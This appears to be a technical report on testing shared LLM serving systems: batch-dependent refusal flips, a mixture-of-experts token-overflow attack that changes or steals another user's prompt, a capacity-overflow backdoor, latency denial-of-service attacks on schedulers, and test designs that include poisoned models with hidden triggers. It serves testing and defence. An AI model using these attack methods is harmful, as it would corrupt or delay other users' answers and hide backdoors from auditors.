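A model that is almost equally likely to refuse a harmful request or comply with it might switch between the two when the other requests in the batch change. Kadadekar (2026) tested this on three small models at temperature zero in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. The automatically scored result changed on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

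Most of the apparent changes in behaviour were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of them by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. No second person checked those judgements.

A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety results to change more than others. The rate at which responses to safety prompts changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Changes from complying to refusing outnumbered changes from refusing to complying by 159 to 81, so batching made these models slightly more likely to refuse overall.

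Kadadekar also varied the kinds of request that shared a batch of eight and found no overall effect. But the test could only reliably detect differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the estimated rate of genuine changes in the first study. Server records confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes that occurred, 28 were towards complying with a harmful request, which is a good reason to repeat the test with more prompts.

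The best evidence that batching caused the changes comes from rerunning 55 cases that had changed before. Of these, 22 changed again with vLLM's standard settings, and none changed with batch invariance switched on.

### When one user's tokens displace another's

Other requests affect rounding only through their number and lengths, but in some models their content can also affect the answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert layer has many specialised parts, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so it processes each token with only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters.

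If too many tokens go to the same expert, the others sit idle. Some systems therefore limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

capacity = k × C × (tokens in the batch) / n, rounded,

where n is the number of experts, k is the number each token uses, and C is a margin that the operator chooses. When an expert is full, any further tokens skip it and go on to the next layer without its contribution. In the routing method the researchers studied, tokens claim places in the order they appear in the batch, so those at the end are the most likely to miss out.

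The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, used this to change another user's answer. The victim's 12-token prompt asked Mixtral to solve 1+1. It shared a batch with seven other prompts of the same length, all written by the attacker. With C set to 1.6, each expert could take 38 of the batch's 96 tokens.

At first, one expert held 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. The attacker replaced tokens at random and kept the replacements that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had taken all 38 places, so the victim's token had to skip the expert, and the model's most probable answer changed from "2" to "1".

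The experiment was a proof of concept, and it needed several favourable conditions:

- The researchers had to add the capacity limit themselves, because Mixtral's standard version has none.
- The attacker wrote everything else in the batch and could put the victim's prompt last. When the victim's prompt came first, the attack failed.
- The attacker could see the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.
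- The limit had to be tight. The attack failed when C was 2 or more, and at C = 4 the limit equals the whole batch, so no expert can overflow.

The original answer was also fragile, since the model assigned a probability of only 25.9% to "2" and about 20% to "1". The researchers tried the same attack prompts on two similar sums and changed the answer to one of them. Two cases are too few to estimate an attack success rate (ASR). A follow-up, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), used dropped tokens to recover another user's prompt, but the attacker also needed the model's parameters, control over the batch and repeated tries against the same prompt.

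### Do current servers still drop tokens?

The main open serving programs apparently don't drop tokens when an expert is full, at least for the language models that people have checked. vLLM's developers report that they have verified batch invariance for several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B. Xin and colleagues also got identical outputs for Qwen3-30B in both vLLM and SGLang as the other requests changed. Neither result would be likely if full experts were dropping tokens. Providers of closed models rarely publish their routing rules, so outsiders can't rule out the problem in those models.

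Capacity limits haven't disappeared, though. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes them as a way to make language models faster. According to *Capacity Overflow* (2026), mixture-of-experts models for images typically still have them, and an attacker who supplies such a model can use them to hide a backdoor. One expert cancels the harmful behaviour under normal conditions. When a large batch fills that expert, some tokens skip it and the behaviour appears. An audit would miss the backdoor if no expert filled up, even if the input contained the trigger.

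Some newer methods deliberately make a token's route depend on the rest of the batch. With 128 experts and eight per token, a batch of 16 tokens would use about 82 experts if the router spread them evenly, and the server has to load each one from memory. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token only its first few choices, and lets it use other experts only if the server is already loading them for another token in the batch. On Qwen3-30B, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *XShare* (2026) and *BASE* (2026) also choose experts for a whole batch.

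These methods could give an attacker a new way to make answers to other people's requests less accurate. If hostile requests all need the same few experts, ordinary requests in the same batch have fewer to share. In tests by Oncescu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B with three guaranteed experts per token solved 80.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems when tokens could share experts and 51.2% when they couldn't. The gap gives a rough idea of the possible harm, though an attacker probably couldn't remove all the benefit of sharing. With five guaranteed experts, the model solved 80.6% even without sharing, so an operator could limit the risk by guaranteeing more experts.

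Low-precision arithmetic can create a similar dependence. Some servers store numbers in eight bits and choose one scale for the whole batch, based on its largest value. An extreme value in one request makes the rounding coarser for every request in the batch. Xin and colleagues recommend using either a separate scale for each token or a fixed scale. Fixing the order of additions can't solve either problem, because other requests change the calculation itself.

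### A test with changing traffic

To measure these effects, a tester can send the same prompts while the surrounding traffic changes. The prompts should all be run at temperature zero and include both questions with known answers and harmful requests that the model should refuse.

The tester first runs each prompt several times with no other traffic. The answers should be identical but may not be. On one type of graphics processor, Qi and colleagues got different answers from repeated runs of a single request until they switched off part of the standard software. Without these first runs, such differences would look like effects of traffic.

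The next tests use ordinary traffic and hostile traffic, each at several volumes. At each volume, the two should match in the number and length of requests, so that any difference in results comes from the content of the requests. For a mixture-of-experts model, some hostile requests should be designed to overload particular experts. The server should record which requests shared a batch.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts, of which the model gets 900 right when the server is quiet, has these results.

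| Traffic | Text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Ordinary | 500 | 10 | 9 | 89.9% |
| Hostile | 520 | 40 | 8 | 86.8% |

Hostile traffic changed hardly more text than ordinary traffic, but it caused four times as many new errors. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares the two middle columns. If traffic only changed answers at random, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would be equally likely. The 10 to 9 split under ordinary traffic is consistent with that, but a split at least as uneven as the 40 to 8 under hostile traffic would happen by chance only about three times in a million. Requests that time out need their own column because they have no answer to mark.

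Rare changes require many prompts. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 1,900 to detect a change that affects 0.16% of refusals.

Two further checks help find the cause. Zhao and colleagues rerun a suspicious request under controlled conditions and look at the first token that differs. If the original token was almost as probable as the new one, rounding is a likely explanation, but if the original was very improbable, the server may have mixed up two users' data. The tester can also repeat all the tests with batch invariance switched on. Changes that disappear probably came from rounding, and any that remain suggest the content of other requests is affecting the answer.

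A customer of a commercial service can run only part of this test, because they can't see or remove other people's traffic. They can still send the quiet, ordinary and hostile versions in random order over the same hours, so that the effects of a busy period aren't mistaken for the effects of an attack.

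## Hostile traffic on a shared AI service

Hostile requests can change other people's answers by sharing a batch with them, and they can also delay those answers. A traditional availability attack floods a server with more requests than it can handle. In a September survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that an attacker can instead make each request require an unusually large amount of computation. Such a request can be short and look normal, so a filter that counts requests or checks their size could easily miss it. The answer may also be correct, and then an accuracy monitor would miss the attack too.

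### Measures of speed

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. The rest of the wait depends on the time per token and the length of the answer. Throughput is the number of tokens or requests a service completes per second.

Tail latency is the response time of the slowest requests, usually measured by P99, the time within which 99% of requests get a response. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a 2026 guide, recommends reporting the median and one or two tail values, because a few very slow requests can dominate an average and the median doesn't reflect them. In one attack test in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the mean time to first token was 1.07 seconds but the P99 was only 0.56 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests must have waited about 52 seconds or more on average.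 Some studies omit tail values, including *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which gives averages and medians and recommends adding P90 and P99.

The share of requests completed on time depends on the deadline. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the increase in missed deadlines in percentage points, because a well-run service misses almost none and a ratio to a number near zero means little. They also recommend reporting goodput, the number of useful requests completed per second.

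### A test with 10% hostile requests

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with vLLM on one graphics processor and received 20 requests a minute. When 10% of these were hostile requests that produced very long answers, time to first token rose two- to threefold, and throughput fell from about 80 to under 60 tokens a second.

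A related test of defences, using another version of the attack, gives more exact figures.

| Traffic and defence | Requests running at once | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 2.2 | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| 10% hostile, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
| Answers capped at 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |
| Rate limit for each user | 16.4 | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
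| Suspicious answers stopped early | 26.0 | 68.0 ms | 44.2 |

The attack added about 18 milliseconds to the time to first token, which few people would notice. Hostile requests filled only a small part of the server's memory, so the service was far from collapse.

The throughput figure is probably the speed of each answer, not the server's total output. Ordinary answers to one set of questions averaged about 424 tokens, so producing 20 a minute would require about 141 tokens a second, well above 80. With 17 answers running at 60 tokens a second each, the server would have produced about 1,000 tokens a second, roughly six times as many as before the attack. Total throughput can therefore rise during an attack while the service gets worse for other users.

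Miao and colleagues also tested 1% hostile traffic, which caused "noticeable fluctuations in response latency", but they don't report by what factor latency increased. At 20 requests a minute, 1% is one hostile request every five minutes. The longest answer the server allowed would take about three and a half minutes at 80 tokens a second, so the service would usually have had either one hostile answer in progress or none, which could explain the fluctuations.

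Capping the length of answers was one of the most effective defences, though it also cuts off legitimate long answers. Rate limits did little because hostile requests arrived no more often than ordinary ones. Stopping suspicious answers early made the service slower, apparently because later hostile requests quickly used the freed capacity.

Limits on individual users can also fail before a request reaches the model. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) tested a gateway, software that distributes requests among servers. Each customer could send 15 requests a minute, but the main servers together accepted only 12. After one customer sent 14, the gateway routed another customer's request to a server in Europe instead of the United States.

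### Attacking the serving software

Wang and colleagues reported in February that long answers alone do little harm to other users. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model with vLLM and made 50% to 75% of the requests hostile. Other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%, and their time per token by about 7%. With continuous batching, new requests don't have to wait for a long answer to finish.

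The 5.7% increase does not necessarily contradict the two- to threefold increase in the November test, because the baselines were very different. In another test of the same model, Wang and colleagues measured an ordinary time to first token of 150 milliseconds. A 5.7% increase on that would be about 9 milliseconds, compared with 18 milliseconds in the defence test by Miao and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the scheduler, the part of the serving software that decides which requests run. When hostile requests fill the memory set aside for the server's cache, new requests must wait, and the server may interrupt unfinished answers and repeat some of the work later. The attack made ordinary users wait much longer.

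| Model | Mean time to first token | P99 time to first token | Mean time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 s → 11.05 s | 0.27 s → 400 s | 35 ms → 194 ms |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 s → 97.83 s | 0.21 s → 168 s | 68 ms → 244 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s → 5.31 s | 0.14 s → 110 s | 38 ms → 90 ms |

On Qwen, at least 1% of requests waited 400 seconds or more, while the other 99% averaged no more than about seven seconds. On Gemma, the mean wait was more than half the 99th-percentile wait, so long waits were probably common.

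The number of hostile requests was a poor predictor of the damage. The attack on Qwen used 180 requests, while an older attack used 4,613 and left the mean time to first token at 0.12 seconds, slightly below normal.

Attacks on answer length can also do serious harm. One raised the DeepSeek model's mean time to first token to 13.29 seconds, compared with 5.31 seconds for the scheduler attack in the table. The protection from continuous batching seems to last only while the server has spare memory.

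These results come from small servers with vLLM's default settings and no memory quota for each customer. At the same attack strength, spreading the model over more processors greatly reduced the delays, and eight processors largely stopped the attack. Wang and colleagues also expect quotas, length caps and fairer queues to weaken it. The increase of more than 700-fold on Gemma therefore does not predict what would happen at a large provider. Changing the queue can create other weaknesses. *Jumping the Line* (2026) found that users can manipulate schedulers that rely on predicted answer lengths.

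### When a slowdown becomes a failure

In their survey, Gu and colleagues classify attacks by the part of the system they overload. They place the scheduler attack among attacks on shared serving resources. *Chatter Attack* came out after the survey, but its attack fits their category of attacks that lengthen a model's output or reasoning.

They also give a formula for how much a slowdown in one stage affects the whole response. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times as slow, the total time grows by a factor of

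1 + f × (A − 1).

Before the attack, a 424-token answer from the November service takes 0.02 seconds to start and about 5.4 seconds to write. The start is only 0.4% of the total, so tripling it makes the response just 0.8% longer. The drop from 78.8 to 60.3 tokens a second has a much larger effect, raising the total to about 7.1 seconds. The answer still meets a ten-second deadline, but the attack makes it miss a six-second one.

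The formula doesn't include queues. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on a system that answers easy questions about images on a small device and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker altered images so that the small model became less certain. This raised demand on the cloud model 2.16-fold without any extra requests. Other users' P99 latency rose more, between 2.26-fold and 12.8-fold, depending on the arrival pattern.

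### A queue with one server

A simple queue shows how a moderate increase in work can cause a huge increase in waiting. Suppose a server handles one job at a time, in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random, on average one every two seconds, and each takes exactly one second. The server is busy 50% of the time. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

mean wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ)),

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, S is the length of a job in seconds, E[S²] is the average of its square, and ρ is utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. Here the mean wait is 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 seconds.

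Now let 10% of the jobs take ten seconds, with the same number of arrivals. The average job takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 seconds, so utilisation rises to 0.5 × 1.9 = 95%. The average square is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the mean wait is

0.5 × 10.9 / (2 × 0.05) = 54.5 seconds.

| Share of jobs that take ten seconds | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.5 s |
| 1% | 54.5% | 1.1 s |
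| 5% | 72.5% | 5.4 s |
| 10% | 95% | 54.5 s |
| 11% | 99.5% | 594.5 s |
| 12% | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait becomes 109 times as long because the server has only a tenth as much idle time, which multiplies the wait by 10, and the average squared job length is 10.9 times as large. If every job took 1.9 seconds instead, utilisation would still be 95%, but the mean wait would be only 18 seconds. Occasional very long jobs increase the mean wait beyond their effect on utilisation because many short jobs get stuck behind them.

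By the same calculation, a length cap that stopped the long jobs after five seconds would reduce utilisation to 70% and the mean wait to 2.8 seconds.

Real AI servers process requests in batches, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the delay on any actual service. The waits are also long-run averages, so a short test that starts with an empty queue would usually measure shorter waits.

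### How load generators hide delays

Testers measure delays with a load generator, a program that sends requests and times the responses. *LLMRunner* (2026) distinguishes two designs. An open-loop generator sends requests at a chosen rate whether or not earlier ones have finished. A closed-loop generator simulates a fixed number of users, each of whom waits for a response before sending another request.

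In a May paper from Google, *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) argue that load generators with a fixed number of concurrent requests hide the worst delays. When the server slows down, they send requests more slowly too, so the queue never grows as long as it would with real traffic. In the one-server example, a generator that kept one request in progress would measure no waiting, even if 10% of jobs were long.

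A similar error can occur when the generator pauses along with the server. Suppose a tester plans to send one request a second for 100 seconds, and the service normally answers in 0.1 seconds but freezes for 20 seconds. If the generator waits for each answer before sending the next request, it sends one request during the freeze and skips the next 19. It records 80 fast responses and one slow one, with a mean of about 0.35 seconds. If it keeps to the schedule, 20 requests are delayed, the mean is about 2.2 seconds, and 5% of requests wait 16 seconds or more. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* calls this error coordinated omission and recommends measuring each delay from the time the generator should have sent the request.

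Chandrasekar and Kramberger support their point about fixed concurrency with theory, but their experiments measured the opposite error, in which the load generator adds false delay. They tested several generators on a simulated server that responded almost instantly. At 1,000 requests a second, single-process generators added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay because they couldn't process the responses fast enough. The researchers' own generator, which splits the work among several processes, added 0.63 milliseconds. Testers should therefore try their generator on a simulated server first, or they could mistake its delays for damage from an attack.

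*LLMRunner* favours closed-loop tests with pauses for reading, because they are closer to how people use a chatbot. An employee usually waits for one answer before asking the next question. A test of hostile traffic also needs at least some requests that arrive on a fixed schedule, because other employees keep arriving however slow the service is and an attacker has no reason to slow down.

A load test also needs more than one traffic level. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend raising the request rate in steps until the server can't keep up. In the one-server example, the server reaches that point at one request a second with ordinary jobs and at about 0.53 when 10% of jobs are long. The model's settings also affect capacity. In one of their comparisons, a server produced 21% more tokens a second at temperature zero than at 0.7, so a test at temperature zero could overstate how much ordinary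 traffic a service can handle.

### Trading quality for speed

A service can stay fast under heavy load by giving shorter or poorer answers. Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *BELLMAN*, tested a Microsoft system designed to do this. It monitors the time between tokens and, when that delay starts to rise, instructs the model to write answers 5% to 20% shorter. The researchers used it with a 27-billion-parameter model that summarised technical papers.

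During a busy period, the controller reduced total response time by a factor of up to eight. The service also completed 19% more requests and used about 25% less energy. The median cut in length was only 8%, but small cuts can have large effects when a server is nearly full. In the one-server queue at 95% utilisation, making every job 8% shorter would reduce the mean wait from 54.5 to about 18 seconds.

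The measured loss of quality was small. A judge compared each summary with one from the run without the controller. Median similarity was 87% while the controller was shortening answers and 88% when it wasn't. However, similarity doesn't measure correctness. A contract summary could be very similar to the other one and still leave out the one clause an employee needs. Reddy and colleagues don't recommend the method for coding.

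They also didn't test hostile traffic. An attacker might be able to trigger the controller and shorten other people's answers, while the hostile requests still produced long answers despite the instruction to be brief. Response times would then look better than without the controller, but the attack would have reduced the quality of other people's answers.

Defences can cause similar harm. In a test that Gu and colleagues describe, limits on requests to the cloud model reduced ordinary users' P99 from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds during an attack related to GateDrain. But the service then rejected 52.1% of legitimate cloud requests from users who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%, and estimated accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

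Companies also make this trade-off when they are not under attack. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium because some users had very long delays. A test that measured only speed would have shown an improvement, but users complained about worse results, and according to LeadDev, the company later acknowledged that the change was a mistake. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to test high effort as the default for business customers, despite the extra delay.

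Gu and colleagues call for tests that measure accuracy and timing together under hostile load. For example, a company could send 1,000 ordinary requests to its chatbot during an attack and try three settings.

| Setting | Correct | On time | Correct and on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 900 | 400 | 360 |
| Shorter answers | 800 | 950 | 760 |
| Very short answers | 500 | 990 | 495 |

Full answers are the most accurate and very short ones are the fastest, but shorter answers give the most employees a correct response in time. To fill in the last column, the company has to record for each request whether the answer was correct and whether it was on time. If it had only the separate totals for full answers, it could work out only that between 300 and 400 were both correct and on time.

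## How a load test differs from a robustness test

In a robustness test, testers change the content of the inputs or the operating conditions and compare performance with a baseline, as with the Princeton robustness ratios. In a load test, they increase a quantity, such as requests per minute, the hostile share of traffic, instructions per request or hours of operation, to find the level at which performance breaks down and how long the system takes to recover.

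A load test of a company's chatbot might send it an employee's ordinary question from 10, 50 and then 200 simulated employees at once, while a robustness test might reword that question to mislead the chatbot.

The boundary between load tests and robustness tests is a convention. An older definition of robustness from the IEEE, an engineering association, covers both. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, quotes that definition as the degree to which a system can function correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Heavy traffic is a stressful condition. IEEE (1990) also defines stress testing separately, as testing a system at or beyond the limits of its specified requirements.

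The same experiment can be both a robustness test and a load test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) treats adding unnecessary text to a question as a robustness test. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026) raised the amount of irrelevant text in steps to 15,000 words, which makes their experiment a load test too. At 15,000 words, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on 200 questions fell only from 98.5% to 98%. But in a sample of five questions, its answers took about eight times as long on average, a slowdown that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

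### Capacity and the breaking point

ISTQB, an organisation that certifies software testers, defines capacity in its *Certified Tester Foundation Level Specialist Syllabus Performance Testing* (2018) as the number of users or transactions a system can support while meeting its stated objectives, so capacity depends on the objectives. In *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20*, Li (2026) raised the number of simultaneous requests to a 72-billion-parameter model running on one graphics processor.

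| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Time within which 95% of answers started | Time within which 95% of answers finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 0.8 s | 15.9 s |
| 4 | 57.1 | 2.9 s | 18.6 s |
| 8 | 93.4 | 6.1 s | 22.2 s |
| 10 | 108.7 | 6.7 s | 23.7 s |
| 16 | 127.7 | 11.0 s | 36.3 s |
| 24 | 120.5 | 37.3 s | 64.1 s |

Every request succeeded at every load level, so the server never reached its breaking point as measured by completion rate. Throughput peaked at 16 requests. The highest level at which 95% of answers started within ten seconds was 10 requests, and with a five-second limit it was 4. Testers should choose the objective before the test, because otherwise they can pick whichever capacity looks best.

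### Replacement rules as a unit of load

Load can also grow inside a single request. Researchers have often measured this by adding instructions, but ordinary instructions can interfere with each other. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. Such a test can't separate the model's limits from the greater difficulty of satisfying all the rules together.

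In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) gives a model a text of random words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. The model has to reproduce the text and apply every rule. The rules don't conflict, and a program can check every word. In November, Kutomanov used this task to test seven models, with 3,695 to 6,961 test points for each. The models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite from Google, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 3 Nano Omni and 3 Ultra from NVIDIA.

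The study has five load axes:

- the length of the text
- the position of a word in the answer
- the replacement density, or the share of words that the model has to replace
- the number of rules
- the position of a rule in the list

It also separates three kinds of error. Suppose the text is "river lamp stone" and the rule is to replace "lamp" with "cloud". A model that skips "river" has lost its place, one that leaves "lamp" unchanged has failed to apply the rule, and one that writes "cloud" instead of "stone" has applied the rule to the wrong word. Kutomanov calls the three measures synchronization, rule execution and misfires. They combine as

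share of correct words = S × [d × H + (1 − d) × (1 − F)],

where S is the share of positions at which the answer and the correct text line up, d is the replacement density, H is the chance of a correct replacement and F is the chance of a misfire. H and F count only words that are in the right place. If S is 90%, d is 25%, H is 95% and F is 1%, about 88% of the words are correct.

The separation changed the interpretation of the October results. The earlier scoring compared answers line by line, so a model that skipped a passage could fail on many later words. Kutomanov rescored the GPT-4o mini answers and found that at most 16% of the original failures were wrong replacements made while the model had kept its place. Most of the original failures probably happened because the model lost track of the text, rather than because it failed to follow the rules.

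### Fitted laws and capacities

Kutomanov fitted a curve, or law, for the effect of each kind of load. The curves use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. Log-odds are 0 at 50% and about 2.9 at 95%. For rule execution, the model is

log-odds = A(length, position in answer) + B(density) + C(number of rules) + D(position in list) + b,

where b reflects how easy or hard a particular request is. Kutomanov first estimated the effect separately for each range of load, then chose the line, hyperbola or other smooth curve that fitted best.

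For example, each time the text doubled in length, GPT-4o mini's log-odds of keeping its place fell by 1.86, which divides the odds by about 6.4. At this rate, a model that starts with 99% of positions correct would have about 94% correct after one doubling and 71% after two.

Kutomanov finds a capacity by following the curve of log-odds from very light load until it reaches zero, where the chance of success is 50%. Suppose the log-odds are 4 with one rule and fall by 0.8 each time the number of rules doubles. They reach zero after five doublings, so the capacity is 32 rules. In the table, an asterisk marks a capacity estimated by extending the curve beyond the measured loads.

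| Model | Rules at 50% correct execution (95% interval) | Answer length at 50% correct execution | Answer length at 50% synchronization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 (32.8–40.4) | 18,382 words* | 13,515 words* |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 (20.9–26.4) | 169,628 words* | 53,647 words* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 (13.4–15.9) | 932 words | Never reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 (15.3–23.2) | 4,524 words | 61,997 words* |
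| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 (8.0–12.6) | 197 words | 8,758 words |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 (29.8–39.4) | 842 words | 29,156 words* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 (15.8–18.1) | 39,459 words | 84,432 words* |

The models' ranking depends on what is measured. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni can handle the second-largest number of rules, but its rule execution falls to 50% in a fairly short answer. Replacement density also affects the models differently. Going from the rarest replacements to replacing every word multiplied the odds of a wrong replacement by 69 for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and divided them by 78 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Kutomanov doesn't explain why some models improved as the load grew.

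A 50% success rate is far too low for most uses. In the invented example with a capacity of 32 rules, the model would drop below 95% after two or three rules. Kutomanov chose 50% because some requests are harder than others, and how much they vary depends on the load. This variation affects the estimated capacity at 95% but not at 50%. One estimate of GPT-4o mini's capacity at 95% was either 5,071 words or 1.9 words, depending on the number of rules assumed when estimating the variation.

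The October paper put GPT-4o mini's capacity at 37 to 38 rules with 95% correct. The November figure is almost the same, 36.4, but with only 50% correct. Kutomanov changed both the scoring and the statistics, so the similar numbers describe very different levels of performance. Anyone who quotes a capacity should also give the success level and the method.

All of this load is inside one request and none of it is hostile, so the results don't show how many users a server can handle or how well a model resists an attacker. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing hostile load, because it raises adversarial pressure step by step during a conversation.

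### Testing two stresses together

In the October results, GPT-4o mini's capacity fell from 37 or 38 rules to 18 or 19 when it had to replace every word. A limit measured under one stress can therefore be much too high when a second is added. Testers can measure such effects with a factorial design, in which they try every combination of conditions.

Here is an invented example with two kinds of input and two levels of traffic. The figures are the shares of correct answers.

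| | Idle server | Busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 95% | 93% |
| Adversarial inputs | 85% | 70% |

Adversarial inputs alone cost 10 percentage points, and load alone costs 2. If the effects simply added up, accuracy with both would be 83%. The measured figure is 70%, so the interaction is

70 − 85 − 93 + 95 = −13 percentage points.

A company that ran only the two separate tests would expect 17 wrong answers in 100 during a combined attack and get 30. One possible cause of the extra errors is a filter that normally catches adversarial inputs but times out when the server is busy.

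With 400 independent prompts in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 400] ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

The 95% interval is about −20 to −6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Halving the standard error would take four times as many prompts. Using the same prompts in all four cells would usually reduce the standard error too, because differences in prompt difficulty would largely cancel, but the calculation would have to account for the pairing.

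The formula also assumes the answers are independent, but a server fault could affect all 400 answers from one busy hour. Testers should repeat each traffic level several times, in random order, and check that the interaction appears in most repeats.

The conclusion also depends on the scale. In log-odds, which Kutomanov uses, the interaction in the example is −0.53 with a standard error of 0.35, and the 95% interval of about −1.2 to 0.2 includes zero. If the effects were separate on this scale, the expected accuracy would be about 80%, because the same change in log-odds lowers accuracy by more percentage points when accuracy is already lower. Percentage points are more useful to a company that wants to know how many wrong answers to expect, while log-odds are more useful to a researcher who asks whether one stress makes the model more sensitive to another. Either scale is reasonable if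 the testers choose it in advance.

In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran a factorial test that varied software choices rather than attacks. They measured how fast the serving program vLLM leaked memory, meaning it kept memory it no longer needed.

| | Older engine | Newer engine |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone | 13 KB per hour | 1.8 KB per hour |
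| vLLM inside NVIDIA's Triton server | 157 KB per hour | 5.9 KB per hour |

The older engine leaked 157 KB an hour inside Triton. Adding the separate effects predicts a leak of about 17 KB an hour, and multiplying them predicts about 43 KB, so the combination looks worse than expected either way. But Cotroneo and Cukic ran each combination only once, and the software versions also differed, so the size of the interaction is uncertain.

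### Adding a poisoned model

A tester can add data poisoning by running the same test on two models, one trained on clean data and one trained the same way with poison added. The test also needs separate cells for inputs that contain the trigger, because ordinary questions may not reveal a backdoor. The trigger in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) was an emotional writing style. Seven poisoned models in that paper were 94.45% to 96% accurate on a news-sorting task, but the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.9%.

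Extending the invented example gives 12 cells, or 4,800 answers at 400 per cell.

| Model | Server | Correct on normal inputs | Correct on adversarial inputs | ASR on trigger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Idle | 95% | 85% | 0% |
| Clean | Busy | 93% | 70% | 0% |
| Poisoned | Idle | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Poisoned | Busy | 93% | 70% | 90% |

Both models have the same accuracy scores, so the poison is visible only in the results on trigger inputs. The last column also shows that the backdoor is more dangerous on a busy server, perhaps because a check on the model's answers times out. If the poisoned model had scored 60% instead of 70% on adversarial inputs under load, the drop would suggest that poisoning had also weakened its resistance to other attacks.

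The clean model serves as a control, as in the tests of command-line agents. Several poisoned models with different random seeds would be better than one. The tester has to know the trigger, so the design can't show that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

A non-exhaustive search found no published studies that combine data poisoning, adversarial inputs and traffic load. The closest was *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025), which varied the attack rate from 30% to 100% on a robot controlled by a language model. Performance fell as attacks became more common. Among mixed obstacles, the decline levelled off above an attack rate of about 70%, because navigation had become the main difficulty. The researchers describe this interaction as weak.

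### Soak tests

A soak test, which ISTQB calls endurance testing, runs a system under load for many hours to find problems that build up slowly. Li kept ten requests in progress for 24 hours. All 36,740 requests succeeded, and the server produced 108.84 tokens a second, nearly the same as in the short test. But Li measured answer quality separately, so the soak test can't show whether accuracy fell during the 24 hours.

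Problems can also build up without affecting users at first. Cotroneo and Cukic ran six set-ups for 36 hours each and found a memory leak in every one, but response times, throughput and the share of completed requests did not noticeably worsen. The fastest leak would take up only about 110 MB in 30 days.

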